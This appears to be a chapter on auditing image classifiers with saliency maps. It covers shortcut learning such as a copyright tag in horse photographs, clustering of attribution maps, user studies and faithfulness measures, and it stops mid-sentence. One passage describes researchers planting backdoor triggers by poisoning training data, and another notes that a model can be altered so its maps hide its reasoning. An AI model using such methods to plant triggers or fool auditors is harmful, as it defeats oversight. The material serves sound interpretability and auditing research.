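The attention maps of vision-language models kept marking patches that hardly affected the answer. But a map can also mark the same spot in many images because the model really uses that spot. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a classifier whose maps marked the lower left corner of quite different horse photographs. The corner contained a source tag, a small copyright mark from the website the pictures came from, and the classifier relied on it to recognise horses. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions.)

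The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images in 20 classes. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. The tag appeared in both the training and test images, so relying on it improved the test results, and nobody had noticed it for almost a decade.

The classifier uses Fisher vectors, a method older than modern neural networks. It describes the edge patterns in many small patches of a greyscale copy of the photograph, summarises those descriptions, and multiplies the summary by fixed weights. It does this for the whole image and separately for strips and quarters, so it can learn that a pattern matters only in one corner.

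Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the Fisher vector classifier with a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The two ranked horse photographs above the others almost equally well, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Their maps were very different, and the network's marked the horse and rider.

### Erasing the tag and adding it

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited individual photographs to test whether the tag affected the Fisher vector classifier:

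| Photograph | Source tag | Classifier detects a horse |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | original | yes |
| Same horse | erased | no |
| Sports car on a meadow | none | no |
| Same sports car | added | yes |

In another horse photograph, erasing the tag also removed the bright patch in the corner of the map. The rest of the map and the neural network's output did not change.

These edits show that the tag can determine the result, but a few examples aren't enough to estimate how often it does. Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared horse photographs with and without the tag across the test set. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the horses when the tag was present, while the tag made little difference to the network.

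A comparison like this is weaker evidence than an edit, because photographs from one website may be alike in other ways. The same analysis suggested that both models relied on the hurdles in show-jumping pictures, but the network's maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles. Photographs with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, which may be why the network did well on them.

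Some earlier evidence also suggested that the Fisher vector maps were informative. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) ran a kind of deletion test on them, replacing the highest-ranked regions with random features. The classifier's score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order.

### Sorting thousands of maps by similarity

An auditor who looks at ten horse maps might see only two with a bright corner and think nothing of it. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that people can inspect a few groups instead of every map. It works as follows:

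1. Compute a map of every image in a class. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. They added up the scores within each cell of a 20 by 20 grid. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph. Each map is a point, and a line links it to its nearest neighbours, the maps most similar to it. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the number of maps.
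4. Find clusters, which are groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the rest.
5. Look at the images and maps in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

The fourth step uses the matrix $L = D - W$. An entry of $W$ is 1 if the two maps are linked and 0 otherwise, and the diagonal of $D$ gives each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of completely separate groups of maps.

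For example, suppose three maps with a bright corner are all linked to each other, and so are three maps with a bright centre. If no link joins the two groups, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. With one link between the groups, they become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The second eigenvalue is no longer zero, but the large gap after it still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$ to compare classes of different sizes.

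For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the gaps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The four clusters contained:

- maps that marked a horse and rider
- maps that marked the tag in upright photographs
- maps that marked the tag in wide photographs
- maps that marked hurdles and other surroundings of the sport

The tag produced two clusters, presumably because resizing tall and wide maps to the same square leaves the tag with a different size and position in each. The number of clusters can therefore differ from the number of kinds of evidence.

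Clustering the photographs themselves would not have revealed the tag. The largest gap between their eigenvalues came after the first, which indicates a single cluster, and the same was true of the neural network's horse maps. The tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the map of a classifier that relies on it.

Using SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a flaw in the neural network that they had missed when they looked through its maps by hand. The network needs square images, so they had extended the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and one cluster of maps marked those strips.

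They tested this by filling the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most, and uniform sky blue lowered it less than random colours did. Cropping the photographs instead of padding them also lowered the score. In photographs of other things, a plain strip of a suitable colour raised the "aeroplane" score, and strips at the top and bottom had more effect than strips at the sides.

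The padding experiments were necessary because the maps alone were weak evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues made the network's maps using the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Sixt and colleagues later found that, in two deeper networks, maps made with this setting hardly depended on the class. A bright border might therefore have shown only that the network responded to the border in general, not that the border counted towards "aeroplane".

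### Telling a correct repeated map from a fault

The corner patch in the horse maps is correct because changing the tag changes the classifier's output, and photographs without the tag get different maps. Honegger's separability axiom allows the repeated patch if we apply the axiom only to relevant features.

Both conditions are needed. A fixed picture with a bright lower left corner would pass the first condition on every tagged horse photograph, because removing the marked region would remove the tag. But it would also mark that corner in photographs where the classifier used a hurdle. The average mask for chest X-rays has the same fault.

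An edge drawing could pass both tests. The tag has sharp edges, so a drawing would mark it, and the mark would vanish when someone erased the tag. A second model helps here. An edge drawing would mark the tag for the neural network as well, although erasing the tag left the network's output virtually unchanged. The actual maps marked the tag only for the classifier that used it. (This comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of LRP for the two models.)

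### The same place for different reasons

Even a correct map shows only where the evidence is, not what it consists of. Suppose a model looks for red and for stripes. It adds 2 to the logit for each half of the image that is red and 2 for each half that is striped:

| | Image E | Image F |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | red, no stripes | grey, striped |
| Right half | grey, no stripes | grey, no stripes |
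| Logit | 2 | 2 |
| Map (left, right) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Logit with the left half covered in plain grey | 0 | 0 |
| Logit with all colour removed | 0 | 2 |
| Logit with all stripes smoothed away | 2 | 0 |

The maps are identical, and both are accurate. A deletion test can't distinguish the images either, because covering the left half removes all the evidence in both. We have to change one property and keep the other fixed to find the difference.

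People often supply the missing reason themselves. Bach and colleagues compared maps of sheep photographs and concluded that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool, while the neural network relied on the animal's outline. The Fisher vector maps marked the woolly areas, which also have a typical colour, and they would look the same if the classifier had used that colour. We can rule out colour only because we know that the classifier works on greyscale copies.

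Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to distinguish smiling from unsmiling faces in photographs that all had a watermark in the lower right corner. The watermark was usually bold for smiling faces and faint for the others. The network learned to count a bold watermark towards "smiling" and against "not smiling". An auditor can see from the signs in the maps which way the watermark counted, but can't tell from a bright corner that the watermark's opacity was what mattered.

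### Clustering attributions from deeper layers

Delzer and Bender argue that evidence that overlaps in the image may be easier to separate inside the network. They give background texture and a colour cast as examples, since both can cover the whole picture. An attribution method can stop at a hidden layer and score each of that layer's channels at each location. Channels in deeper layers often respond to properties that people recognise, so SpRAy may be able to group images by those properties.

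In our example, suppose a hidden layer has one channel for red and another for stripes. If we list the scores for red on the left, red on the right, stripes on the left and stripes on the right, E gets (2, 0, 0, 0) and F gets (0, 0, 2, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If we add up the channels at each location, both images get (2, 0), and the similarity is 1. Listing the scores by channel separates E from F only if the network keeps red and stripes in separate channels.

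Delzer and Bender illustrate the idea with handwritten digits, colouring half of the zeros red and leaving all the other digits white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clusters, and they interpret one as classification by colour and the other as classification by shape. The strokes of a red zero show both its colour and its shape, so a map of where the evidence lies couldn't show which one the model used. But the clusters might partly reflect the visible difference between red and white zeros. Clustering the images themselves, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses, would be a useful control.

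The main experiments were much less encouraging. Delzer and Bender trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets with a known shortcut and used SpRAy to work out which images contained which version of it. In most cases they had only 1,000 images for training and validation, with just 10 in the rarest combination of class and shortcut. The last column of the table gives the share of images in each identified group that really belonged there, from the worst group to the best:

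| Dataset | Shortcut | Versions of the dataset with usable clusters | Correct images per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial images) | background brightness | 2 of 2 | 81.8% to 100% |
| Smiling faces | opacity of the watermark | 1 of 2 | 20.0% to 99.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | colour cast from the hospital | 1 of 2 | 64.5% to 99.8% |
| Follicles (ovarian tissue) | size of the follicle | 1 of 1 | 63.4% to 96.5% |
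| Blond hair | gender | 0 of 2 | – |

(In the second version of Camelyon17, they found usable clusters for one of the two classes.) The 20% comes from a group of 30 faces, of which only 6 belonged there. Delzer and Bender had expected the watermark to be easier, since SpRAy had found the source tag on the horse photographs. But that tag was either present or absent, and it appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures. Every face image had a watermark of continuously varying opacity, and very few faces broke the pattern.

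The choice of layer affected the results more than any other setting, and Delzer and Bender found good layers by trial and error. On Squares, attributions from layer 6 separated bright backgrounds from dark ones well, but at layer 12, the second-to-last, the larger group broke into fragments that matched the background less closely. For the more complicated shortcuts, the last few layers usually worked best.

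They also had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. They knew what the shortcut was and which images contained it, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge, who most needs the method, could get the same results.

Easy-to-interpret maps of the face photographs often led to poor clusters, while rougher-looking maps of Squares led to good ones. Delzer and Bender suggest that maps need to be consistent within a group and distinct between groups, and that this matters more than how good each map looks.

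Some clusters had nothing to do with the intended shortcut. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped a few images by a black bar covering part of the picture, and in the blond-hair dataset it often grouped faces by background colour. The networks may have learned these as real shortcuts, but Delzer and Bender didn't test this by changing the bars or the backgrounds, so the clusters are only leads for further testing.

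### Maps and scores for a named concept

A saliency map shows which places mattered but not which property mattered there, and concept-based methods try to recover that property. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs LRP's backward pass through selected channels only and produces a separate map for each selection. In our example, the map for the red channel would be (2, 0) for E and (0, 0) for F, so the two images would have different maps. Someone still has to work out what each channel responds to, and a channel may respond to several things.

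Concept activation vectors start from examples instead. An auditor collects images with and without a property and trains a linear classifier to separate their hidden activations. The classifier's weights form a vector $v$ that points towards the property. The model's sensitivity to it is

$$S = \nabla_a f \cdot v$$

where $a$ stands for the hidden activations. If the hidden layer in our example simply records the total amount of red and the total amount of stripes, the gradient is (2, 2) for both images. The vector for red is (1, 0), so the sensitivity to red is 2 for E and also for F, which contains no red at all. The sensitivity to stripes is 2 for both as well. The method correctly reports that the model responds to both properties, but it can't say which one contributed in which image, for the same reason that a linear classifier's gradient can't.

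An auditor also has to suspect the property before collecting the examples, and nobody had suspected the source tag. With counterfactual images, the auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular property first. Software looks for a small, realistic change to an image that would change the model's answer. For one unsmiling face, Delzer and Bender's software made the watermark bolder without changing the mouth.

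## What auditors wrongly conclude from repeated maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues knew that the horse classifier used the source tag because its prediction changed when they erased the tag. An auditor may stop before that step, after noticing that a few dozen maps all mark the same kind of region.

Suppose the maps for fifty husky photographs are all bright on the dog's face. An auditor might conclude that the model follows one stable rule, that the model is sound because it uses the dog, that nothing else in the photographs matters, or that all fifty decisions were made for the same reasons. Any of these conclusions can be false even if every map is accurate.

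### "The model follows one stable rule"

Fifty similar maps are evidence about fifty photographs, and the model may follow a different rule on others. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built such a model in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted twelve triggers in a ResNet-50 by altering a small fraction of its training data and training it for two more passes. For some of the triggers, they pasted a small picture into 1 in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. Afterwards, adding a green star to a photograph of a wallet made the network label the photograph "orangutan" 98% of the time, yet its accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by only 2.9 percentage points. An auditor could study the map of every wallet in an ordinary test set and find no reason to suspect that a star would change the label.

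Casper and colleagues then made the task easier by assuming that the auditor already has images with the trigger. They used sixteen attribution methods from a standard software library to make maps of 100 images with pasted triggers, both for the ResNet-50 and for a VGG-19 with the same triggers. They scored each map by its correlation with a mask that was 1 on the pasted trigger and 0 elsewhere, and used an edge drawing as the baseline.

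| Compared with the edge drawing | Methods |
|---|---|
| Consistently better | occlusion |
| Modestly better on average | gradient, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME, Shapley value sampling |
| No average advantage reported | the other ten, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation |

Even a useful map can have a low correlation. The pasted picture covers about 8% of the image, and a map that marked a tenth of that picture and nothing else would score only about 0.30, although it would show an auditor where the trigger is. But an edge drawing also loses points for marking only part of the pasted picture, and it loses more for marking lines everywhere else, so most of the methods should have beaten it easily.

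Casper and colleagues also caution against relying on occlusion to find every kind of fault. It is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that work together.

### "The maps mark the object, so the model is sound"

The average mask for chest X-rays often marked the right part of the lung without using a model. A map that comes from the model can be just as uninformative. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a husky with two attention maps that look essentially the same, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". An auditor who sees only the husky map will probably think that the model recognises huskies by looking at the dog. But the flute map gives equal support to the claim that the model recognises flutes by looking at the dog.

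Rudin criticizes researchers who demonstrate a method only with maps for the correct label. If the maps are the same for every class, the demonstration looks convincing even if the model is always wrong. Audit software that shows a map only for the predicted class hides the same problem. When the model correctly answers "husky", the auditor sees a map with bright patches on the dog and approves. When it answers "flute", the auditor sees the same patches and may look for something flute-like in the dog, although the map would look the same for any answer.

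One figure isn't enough to show how common this is. Rudin expects it to happen often because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which is true of guided backpropagation but not of every method. Both maps could also be accurate if the dog's face counts against "flute" and the software removes the signs from the attribution values.

An obvious response is to show the maps of several classes side by side. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this helps people. The researchers recruited 950 participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 50 for each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants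 couldn't simply rely on what they already knew.

Two of the four methods tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce saliency maps. BagNet is a classifier that scores small regions of the image separately, adds up the scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. Its maps display those scores, so they are accurate by design.

| | Grad-CAM, bird species | BagNet, bird species | Grad-CAM, ImageNet | BagNet, ImageNet |
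|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 70.8% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Picked the correct class out of four when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Picked the correct class out of four when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | 30.0% | 26.0% |

The first column shows that such judgements are a poor check on predictions. Suppose a bird classifier is right 80% of the time, and a reviewer keeps only the predictions whose Grad-CAM maps look convincing. If the reviewer judges as these participants did, 81% of the predictions kept will be right.

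Seeing four maps at once helped participants when the model was right, especially with Grad-CAM on birds. When the model was wrong, which is when an auditor most needs help, they did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

The study had no group without maps, so it doesn't show that the maps caused people to believe wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues left that group out because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions. They also found almost no correlation between how confident participants were in a prediction and how well the Grad-CAM map located the object, so participants apparently didn't trust a prediction more when its map highlighted the bird. Most participants had little experience of machine learning, and a professional auditor might judge differently.

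### "Nothing else in the image matters"

Rudin grants that saliency maps can be useful for finding out which parts of an image a classifier leaves out. Even this is risky if the model has two pieces of evidence and needs only one. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to the logit for "horse" if it detects a horse, a source tag or both, and another 0.5 if it detects grass. In a photograph with all three, occlusion gives these results:

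| Covered | Logit | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | – |
| Horse | 2.5 | 0 |
| Tag | 2.5 | 0 |
| Grass | 2 | 0.5 |
| Horse and tag together | 0.5 | 2 |

Occlusion normally covers one place at a time, so its map would mark only the grass and be dark over the horse and the tag, which together account for most of the logit. Each score is correct, since covering the tag alone changes nothing. But the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the tag doesn't matter, because it would determine the answer in a photograph without a horse.

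Some of the evidence a model uses has no clear outline for a map to show. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand and knee X-rays and on dog photographs. They added one of three misleading signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to images of other classes changed the model's prediction to that class for more than 85% of them, and as sound if this figure was below 10% for every signal and every class.

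The attribution methods generally marked the tag or the stripes when the test images contained them, but they did not reliably reveal the blur, even in images that had it. An auditor who saw ordinary maps for a model that relied on blur would have no reason to ask about the background.

If an image doesn't contain the tag, its map can't show the tag, so an auditor would have to notice something odd about the rest of the map. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of sound models and tag-reliant models on images without the tag. The average SSIM was between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation, but only 0.32 to 0.42 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They conclude that none of these methods would alert an auditor to an unknown tag.

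The low values mean that the maps differed, so they don't directly support this conclusion. I think the conclusion still holds, but for a reason the values don't reflect.

An auditor has only one model and nothing to compare it with. Two sound networks can also produce quite different maps, as Arun and colleagues found with SmoothGrad on chest X-rays.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the audit itself, with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants looked at a classifier of dog breeds and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using it. One group received a warning about possible misleading signals and the other did not. These are the median ratings:

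| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Signal-reliant model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Signal-reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores from concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the concept scores and the warning gave the signal-reliant model a median rating below the midpoint. The maps were of some use, because without a warning, people who saw them rated the signal-reliant model one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. But people who saw the maps still gave the signal-reliant model a 3, which is not a rejection, and the warning didn't lower that rating.

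### "Both decisions had the same grounds"

The example of red and stripes in the previous section showed that one model can have different grounds for two decisions with identical, accurate maps. Two models can also receive similar maps for the same image when only one of them uses the marked region. Adebayo and colleagues took dog photographs with the tag and measured how closely each map resembled an ideal one that marks only the tag:

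| Average SSIM with the tag-only map | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Model that does not | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

With the gradient, the model that didn't rely on the tag had the closer match. An auditor who took a bright tag as proof of reliance would have wrongly concluded that both models relied on it. The scores are probably high partly because most of a tag-only map is dark, but that applies to both rows. On X-rays of hands, the methods separated the models better, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag-reliant model and 0.46 to 0.61 for the other.

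Even when accurate maps contain the difference between two classes, it may be too small to see. Suppose BagNet divides an image into four regions and scores them 5, 3, 1 and 1 for one species of bird and 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 for another. The totals are 10 and 9.5, so it predicts the first species, but the maps have a cosine similarity of 0.997. Kim and colleagues asked participants to pick out the class that BagNet had predicted, which only required finding the reddest of four maps. On birds, participants identified the predicted class for 50.4% of the correct predictions and 30.0% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps of the leading classes look alike to the human eye.

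Auditors who retrain a model several times also have good reason not to take agreement between the copies' maps as a sign that the grounds shown are real. The evidence comes from *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, in which Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied models that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, using 1,367 images that 25 people had rated. They trained a small network to predict the ratings on top of each of six pretrained image networks, whose weights they left unchanged. They did this ten times per architecture, with different starting weights and different divisions of the data.

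| Architecture | Correlation with human ratings | The same after accounting for image quality | Agreement between the Grad-CAM maps of ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The two VGG models are the best warning. Copies of each model produced almost identical saliency maps but had learned hardly anything about authenticity itself. Their predictions mostly tracked image quality, which people's authenticity ratings also follow closely. An auditor who saw ten matching maps might wrongly feel sure that they showed what makes an image look authentic.

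Agreement between architectures was generally weak. Grad-CAM maps were moderately similar across the four non-VGG architectures but differed from the VGG maps. With a method that masks small squares of the image, the average correlation between architectures was close to zero, except between the two VGG models, where it was 0.35. An auditor therefore can't treat one successful model's map as the explanation of the ratings. The maps may still be correct, since different architectures may use different evidence.

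The copies' maps could also agree more easily because the copies weren't fully retrained. All ten shared the same pretrained network, so Grad-CAM combined the same feature maps each time, and only the weights on those maps could change. Suppose two feature maps have the values (5, 1) and (4, 2). A copy that weights them 1 and 0.5 gets the map (7, 2), and a copy that weights them 0.5 and 1 gets (6.5, 2.5). The copies rank the features differently, but their maps have a cosine similarity of 0.996.

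Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that their measure reflects the stability of only the small network on top, not the whole architecture. They also found no significant correlation between how well the copies' maps agreed on an image and how accurately the models predicted its rating.

### Using maps to decide what to test

Saliency maps can still be useful to an auditor. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, consider attribution methods helpful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but insufficient on their own for explaining a model's internal computation. The methods take little enough compute to run on many inputs, and they can suggest which parts of an input to remove in a proper experiment.

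Some user studies support this modest role. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that labelled animals "wolf" if there was snow in the photograph and "husky" if there wasn't. Graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course first saw ten of its predictions without explanations. Two were wrong: a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The group was small, but the paper reports that explanations of individual predictions then helped the students see why they shouldn't trust the classifier. Their task was easier than looking for an unknown blur, because snow is easy to see and the two mistakes broke the usual pattern.

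*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports another study with huskies and wolves, which measured how well people could predict a model's behaviour after studying examples with maps. A control group saw maps that didn't depend on the model, in case people try harder when given any explanation. For every attribution method tested, people who saw its maps predicted better than the control group. This is good evidence that real maps can teach people something about a model, at least when its shortcut is visible.

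The two kinds of mistake in triage have very different consequences. If a map marks a hospital tag that the model doesn't use, the auditor erases the tag, sees no change and has lost a few minutes. If the auditor approves the model because its maps look ordinary, nobody may ever test the blur or the green star. A strange map is therefore a good reason to run an experiment, but it's risky to skip one just because the maps look ordinary. A developer can also alter a model so that its maps no longer reflect its decisions, without making it less accurate.

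## How to test whether a method can tell inputs apart

An auditor who uses saliency maps to decide what to test should first check that the attribution method can tell one input from another. Some checks need only finished maps, while others need images or networks built so that the evidence is known. The simpler checks are a sensible place to start, because they can reject a method that returns blank maps without a purpose-built dataset. But they are also easy to pass, and even an edge drawing passes several of them.

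### Empty maps and the average map

The first step is to count separately the maps that are zero everywhere, those with the same value everywhere and those with no positive score. Separate counts help because a map of zeros may come from a fault in the code, while a map without positive scores may mean that the model found no evidence. Both happened with the forged photographs. A small sample can miss such maps, and even if none of 60 independent images gets an empty map, the true rate could still be about 5%.

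The next test is to run the method twice on the same image. Honegger found that LIME failed this test for all 5,355 houses in one test set, because it samples at random and so gives a different explanation each time unless the user fixes the random seed. A difference between the maps for two images means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs on one image.

Then measure how much the maps vary. Subtract from each map its own average value, divide the result by its length, and call it $u_i$. (Leave out maps with the same value everywhere, which have no length left, but report how many there were.) The mean map is $m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$, and the average correlation over all pairs of maps is

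$$\bar{c} = \frac{n\|m\|^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

Using the mean map saves a lot of computation, because 1,000 maps form 499,500 pairs but have only one mean. The length $\|m\|$ is also the average similarity between a map and the mean map. If it is 0.9, the average similarity between two maps is 0.81, so a developer can make the same maps look more alike by comparing them with the mean map instead of with each other.

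Subtracting the average value matters because most software draws maps without negative values. Two maps of independent noise, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 before the subtraction and about 0 after it.

A high $\bar{c}$ shows that the maps are alike, but they may still be correct, as with the horse photographs that all had the source tag in one corner. A moderate value can hide a collapse into two groups. If half the maps mark one corner and half mark another, there are only two different maps, but $\bar{c}$ may be only about 0.5. Clustering the maps would reveal the two groups. Random noise and edge drawings vary a lot from image to image, so they do very well on this check.

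These are ordinary statistics, and both Kuturin and colleagues and Arun and colleagues already used parts of the check.

### Separability needs two kinds of pairs

The separability rate is the share of pairs whose maps differ by more than a threshold:

$$R_\tau(P) = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } P \text{ with } d(A_i, A_j) > \tau}{\text{number of pairs in } P}$$

Here $P$ is a list of pairs of images, $A_i$ and $A_j$ are their maps, $d$ is a distance and $\tau$ is the threshold. Honegger published the version of this test with $\tau = 0$ and all possible pairs. On the house-price data, LIME passed in 99.9995% of about 28.7 million comparisons and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, passed in 99.9999%. But LIME adds randomness, and a method that does so hardly ever produces the same output twice, so LIME's score is not evidence that its explanations are good.

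An edge drawing also passes because it changes with the photograph. Raising the threshold doesn't help much, since the outlines of a cat and a fire engine barely overlap.

We can catch both by adding pairs that differ in their pixels but not in the model's evidence, such as a photograph before and after somebody replaces the wallpaper, provided the logit stays the same. Like Honegger's two card payments in rain and sunshine, they should get the same explanation. The useful number is then the rate for pairs with different evidence minus the rate for pairs with the same evidence. These are the values we should expect if the new wallpaper has a pattern of its own:

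| | Pairs with different evidence | Pairs with the same evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Centre blob | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Edge drawing | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Ideal method | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The threshold should be larger than the usual distance between two runs on the same image. Then a method that adds a little noise to a good map can still pass.

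The pairs are hard to find. An unchanged logit suggests that the evidence is the same but doesn't prove it, since a new piece of evidence may have replaced an old one of equal weight. Any difference between the two maps also counts in the method's favor, even if both maps mark the wrong places. The test keeps the target fixed, so the auditor should also run the random-logit test, which compares classes and takes little extra computation.

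### Do images with the same map get the same prediction?

An explanation should at least let us work out what the prediction was. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn this idea into two measures. For a model $f$ and an explanation method $e$, with $x'$ drawn at random from the data:

- Consistency is the probability that $f(x') = f(x)$, given that $e(x') = e(x)$.
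- Sufficiency is the probability that $f(x') = f(x)$, given that the explanation $e(x)$ also applies to $x'$.

In one example, a classifier labels a landscape "savannah" because the picture contains a zebra. Consistency compares this picture with others that have the same explanation. Sufficiency compares it with every picture that contains a zebra, even if the method attributes that picture's label to a baobab tree.

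To estimate consistency, we sort the images into groups with the same explanation. For each image, we count how many others in its group have the same prediction and divide by the number of others:

$$\frac{N_{\text{same}} - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the group and $N_{\text{same}}$ is the number of images in it with this prediction, including the image itself. An image that is alone in its group scores zero. The overall score is the average over all images.

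Suppose ten images share one map, and the model predicts A for six of them and B for four. For each A image, five of the other nine are also A, so it scores 5/9. Each B image scores 3/9. The average score is (6 × 5/9 + 4 × 3/9) / 10, or 0.467.

If a method gives all ten images the same map, its consistency score is the probability that two of them, picked at random, have the same prediction. We can't infer the prediction from the map in this case, so this score is the chance level. It can be high. If a model predicts "no pneumothorax" for 90% of scans, a method that gives every scan the same map will score about 0.82. The consistency score therefore means little unless we compare it with this baseline.

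Two maps with thousands of continuous scores almost never coincide, so unless similar maps are grouped, no two images share a map and the estimated consistency is zero. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with film reviews. A method that highlights every word of a review is perfectly consistent, since identical reviews get identical predictions, but its estimated score was 0.0 because no explanation occurred twice. To prove that no estimator can solve this, they construct two methods that give the same explanations on any finite sample, although one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5.

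The auditor therefore has to treat similar maps as equal, and the choice of groups can change the score completely. The ten images could produce any of these results:

| Grouping | Consistency |
|---|---|
| One group of ten | 0.467 |
| Four A images in one group, the other six in another | 0.68 |
| Five pairs, each with matching predictions | 1 |
| Ten images, each on its own | 0 |

The same thing happens with real data. Dasgupta and colleagues grouped SHAP's scores in several ways on six datasets of tables. These are the consistency scores for two of them, Adult (whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars) and Chess:

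| Grouping | Adult | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Rounded to two decimals | 0.11 | 0.0 |
| Rounded to one decimal | 0.95 | 0.0 |
| Signs only | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Order of the features | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Signs of the top five features | 0.89 | 0.35 |

SHAP's scores always add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two people with the same scores must have the same prediction. Its true consistency is therefore 1, and the 0.02 comes only from the lack of repeats. The grouped scores measure something slightly different, because rounding removes part of the explanation. *DISCRET* (Wu, Keoliya and colleagues, 2024) grouped importance scores by their top-ranked features and found extremely low consistency for most methods that explain an existing model, but rare repeats may also explain some of that.

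For saliency maps, one could divide the image into a coarse grid and group maps by the cell with the highest total score. It is best to fix the grouping before seeing any results and to run the trivial controls through it too. On the film reviews, always highlighting the first word scored 0.37, while highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model scored 0.69. There must also be many more images than groups. When Dasgupta and colleagues tested a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations and perfect consistency, they needed 4,300 records before the estimate reached even 0.9.

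A method's consistency score also depends on the data. When the Adult dataset was split into two populations with different shares of high earners, SHAP had the highest consistency in one population and another method had the highest in the other. An auditor should therefore test with images like those the model will process.

Consistency does not detect the most important kind of collapse within a class. If a classifier recognises some horses by the source tag and others by the rider, a method could give them all the same map and still have perfect consistency, because the prediction is always "horse". A correct method can also have low consistency. The gradient of a linear classifier is the same for every image, so its consistency is no better than chance.

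Sufficiency is harder to measure for saliency maps, because it isn't clear when one image's map "applies" to another image. For this reason, Dasgupta and colleagues measure only consistency for importance scores. An auditor can still test a single marked region by pasting it into other images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

### Swapping maps between images

A map that explains an image should work better on that image than a map made for another one. To check this, score each image with its own map and then with the maps of other images. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of image $i$ with the map of image $j$, the swap difference for $n$ images is

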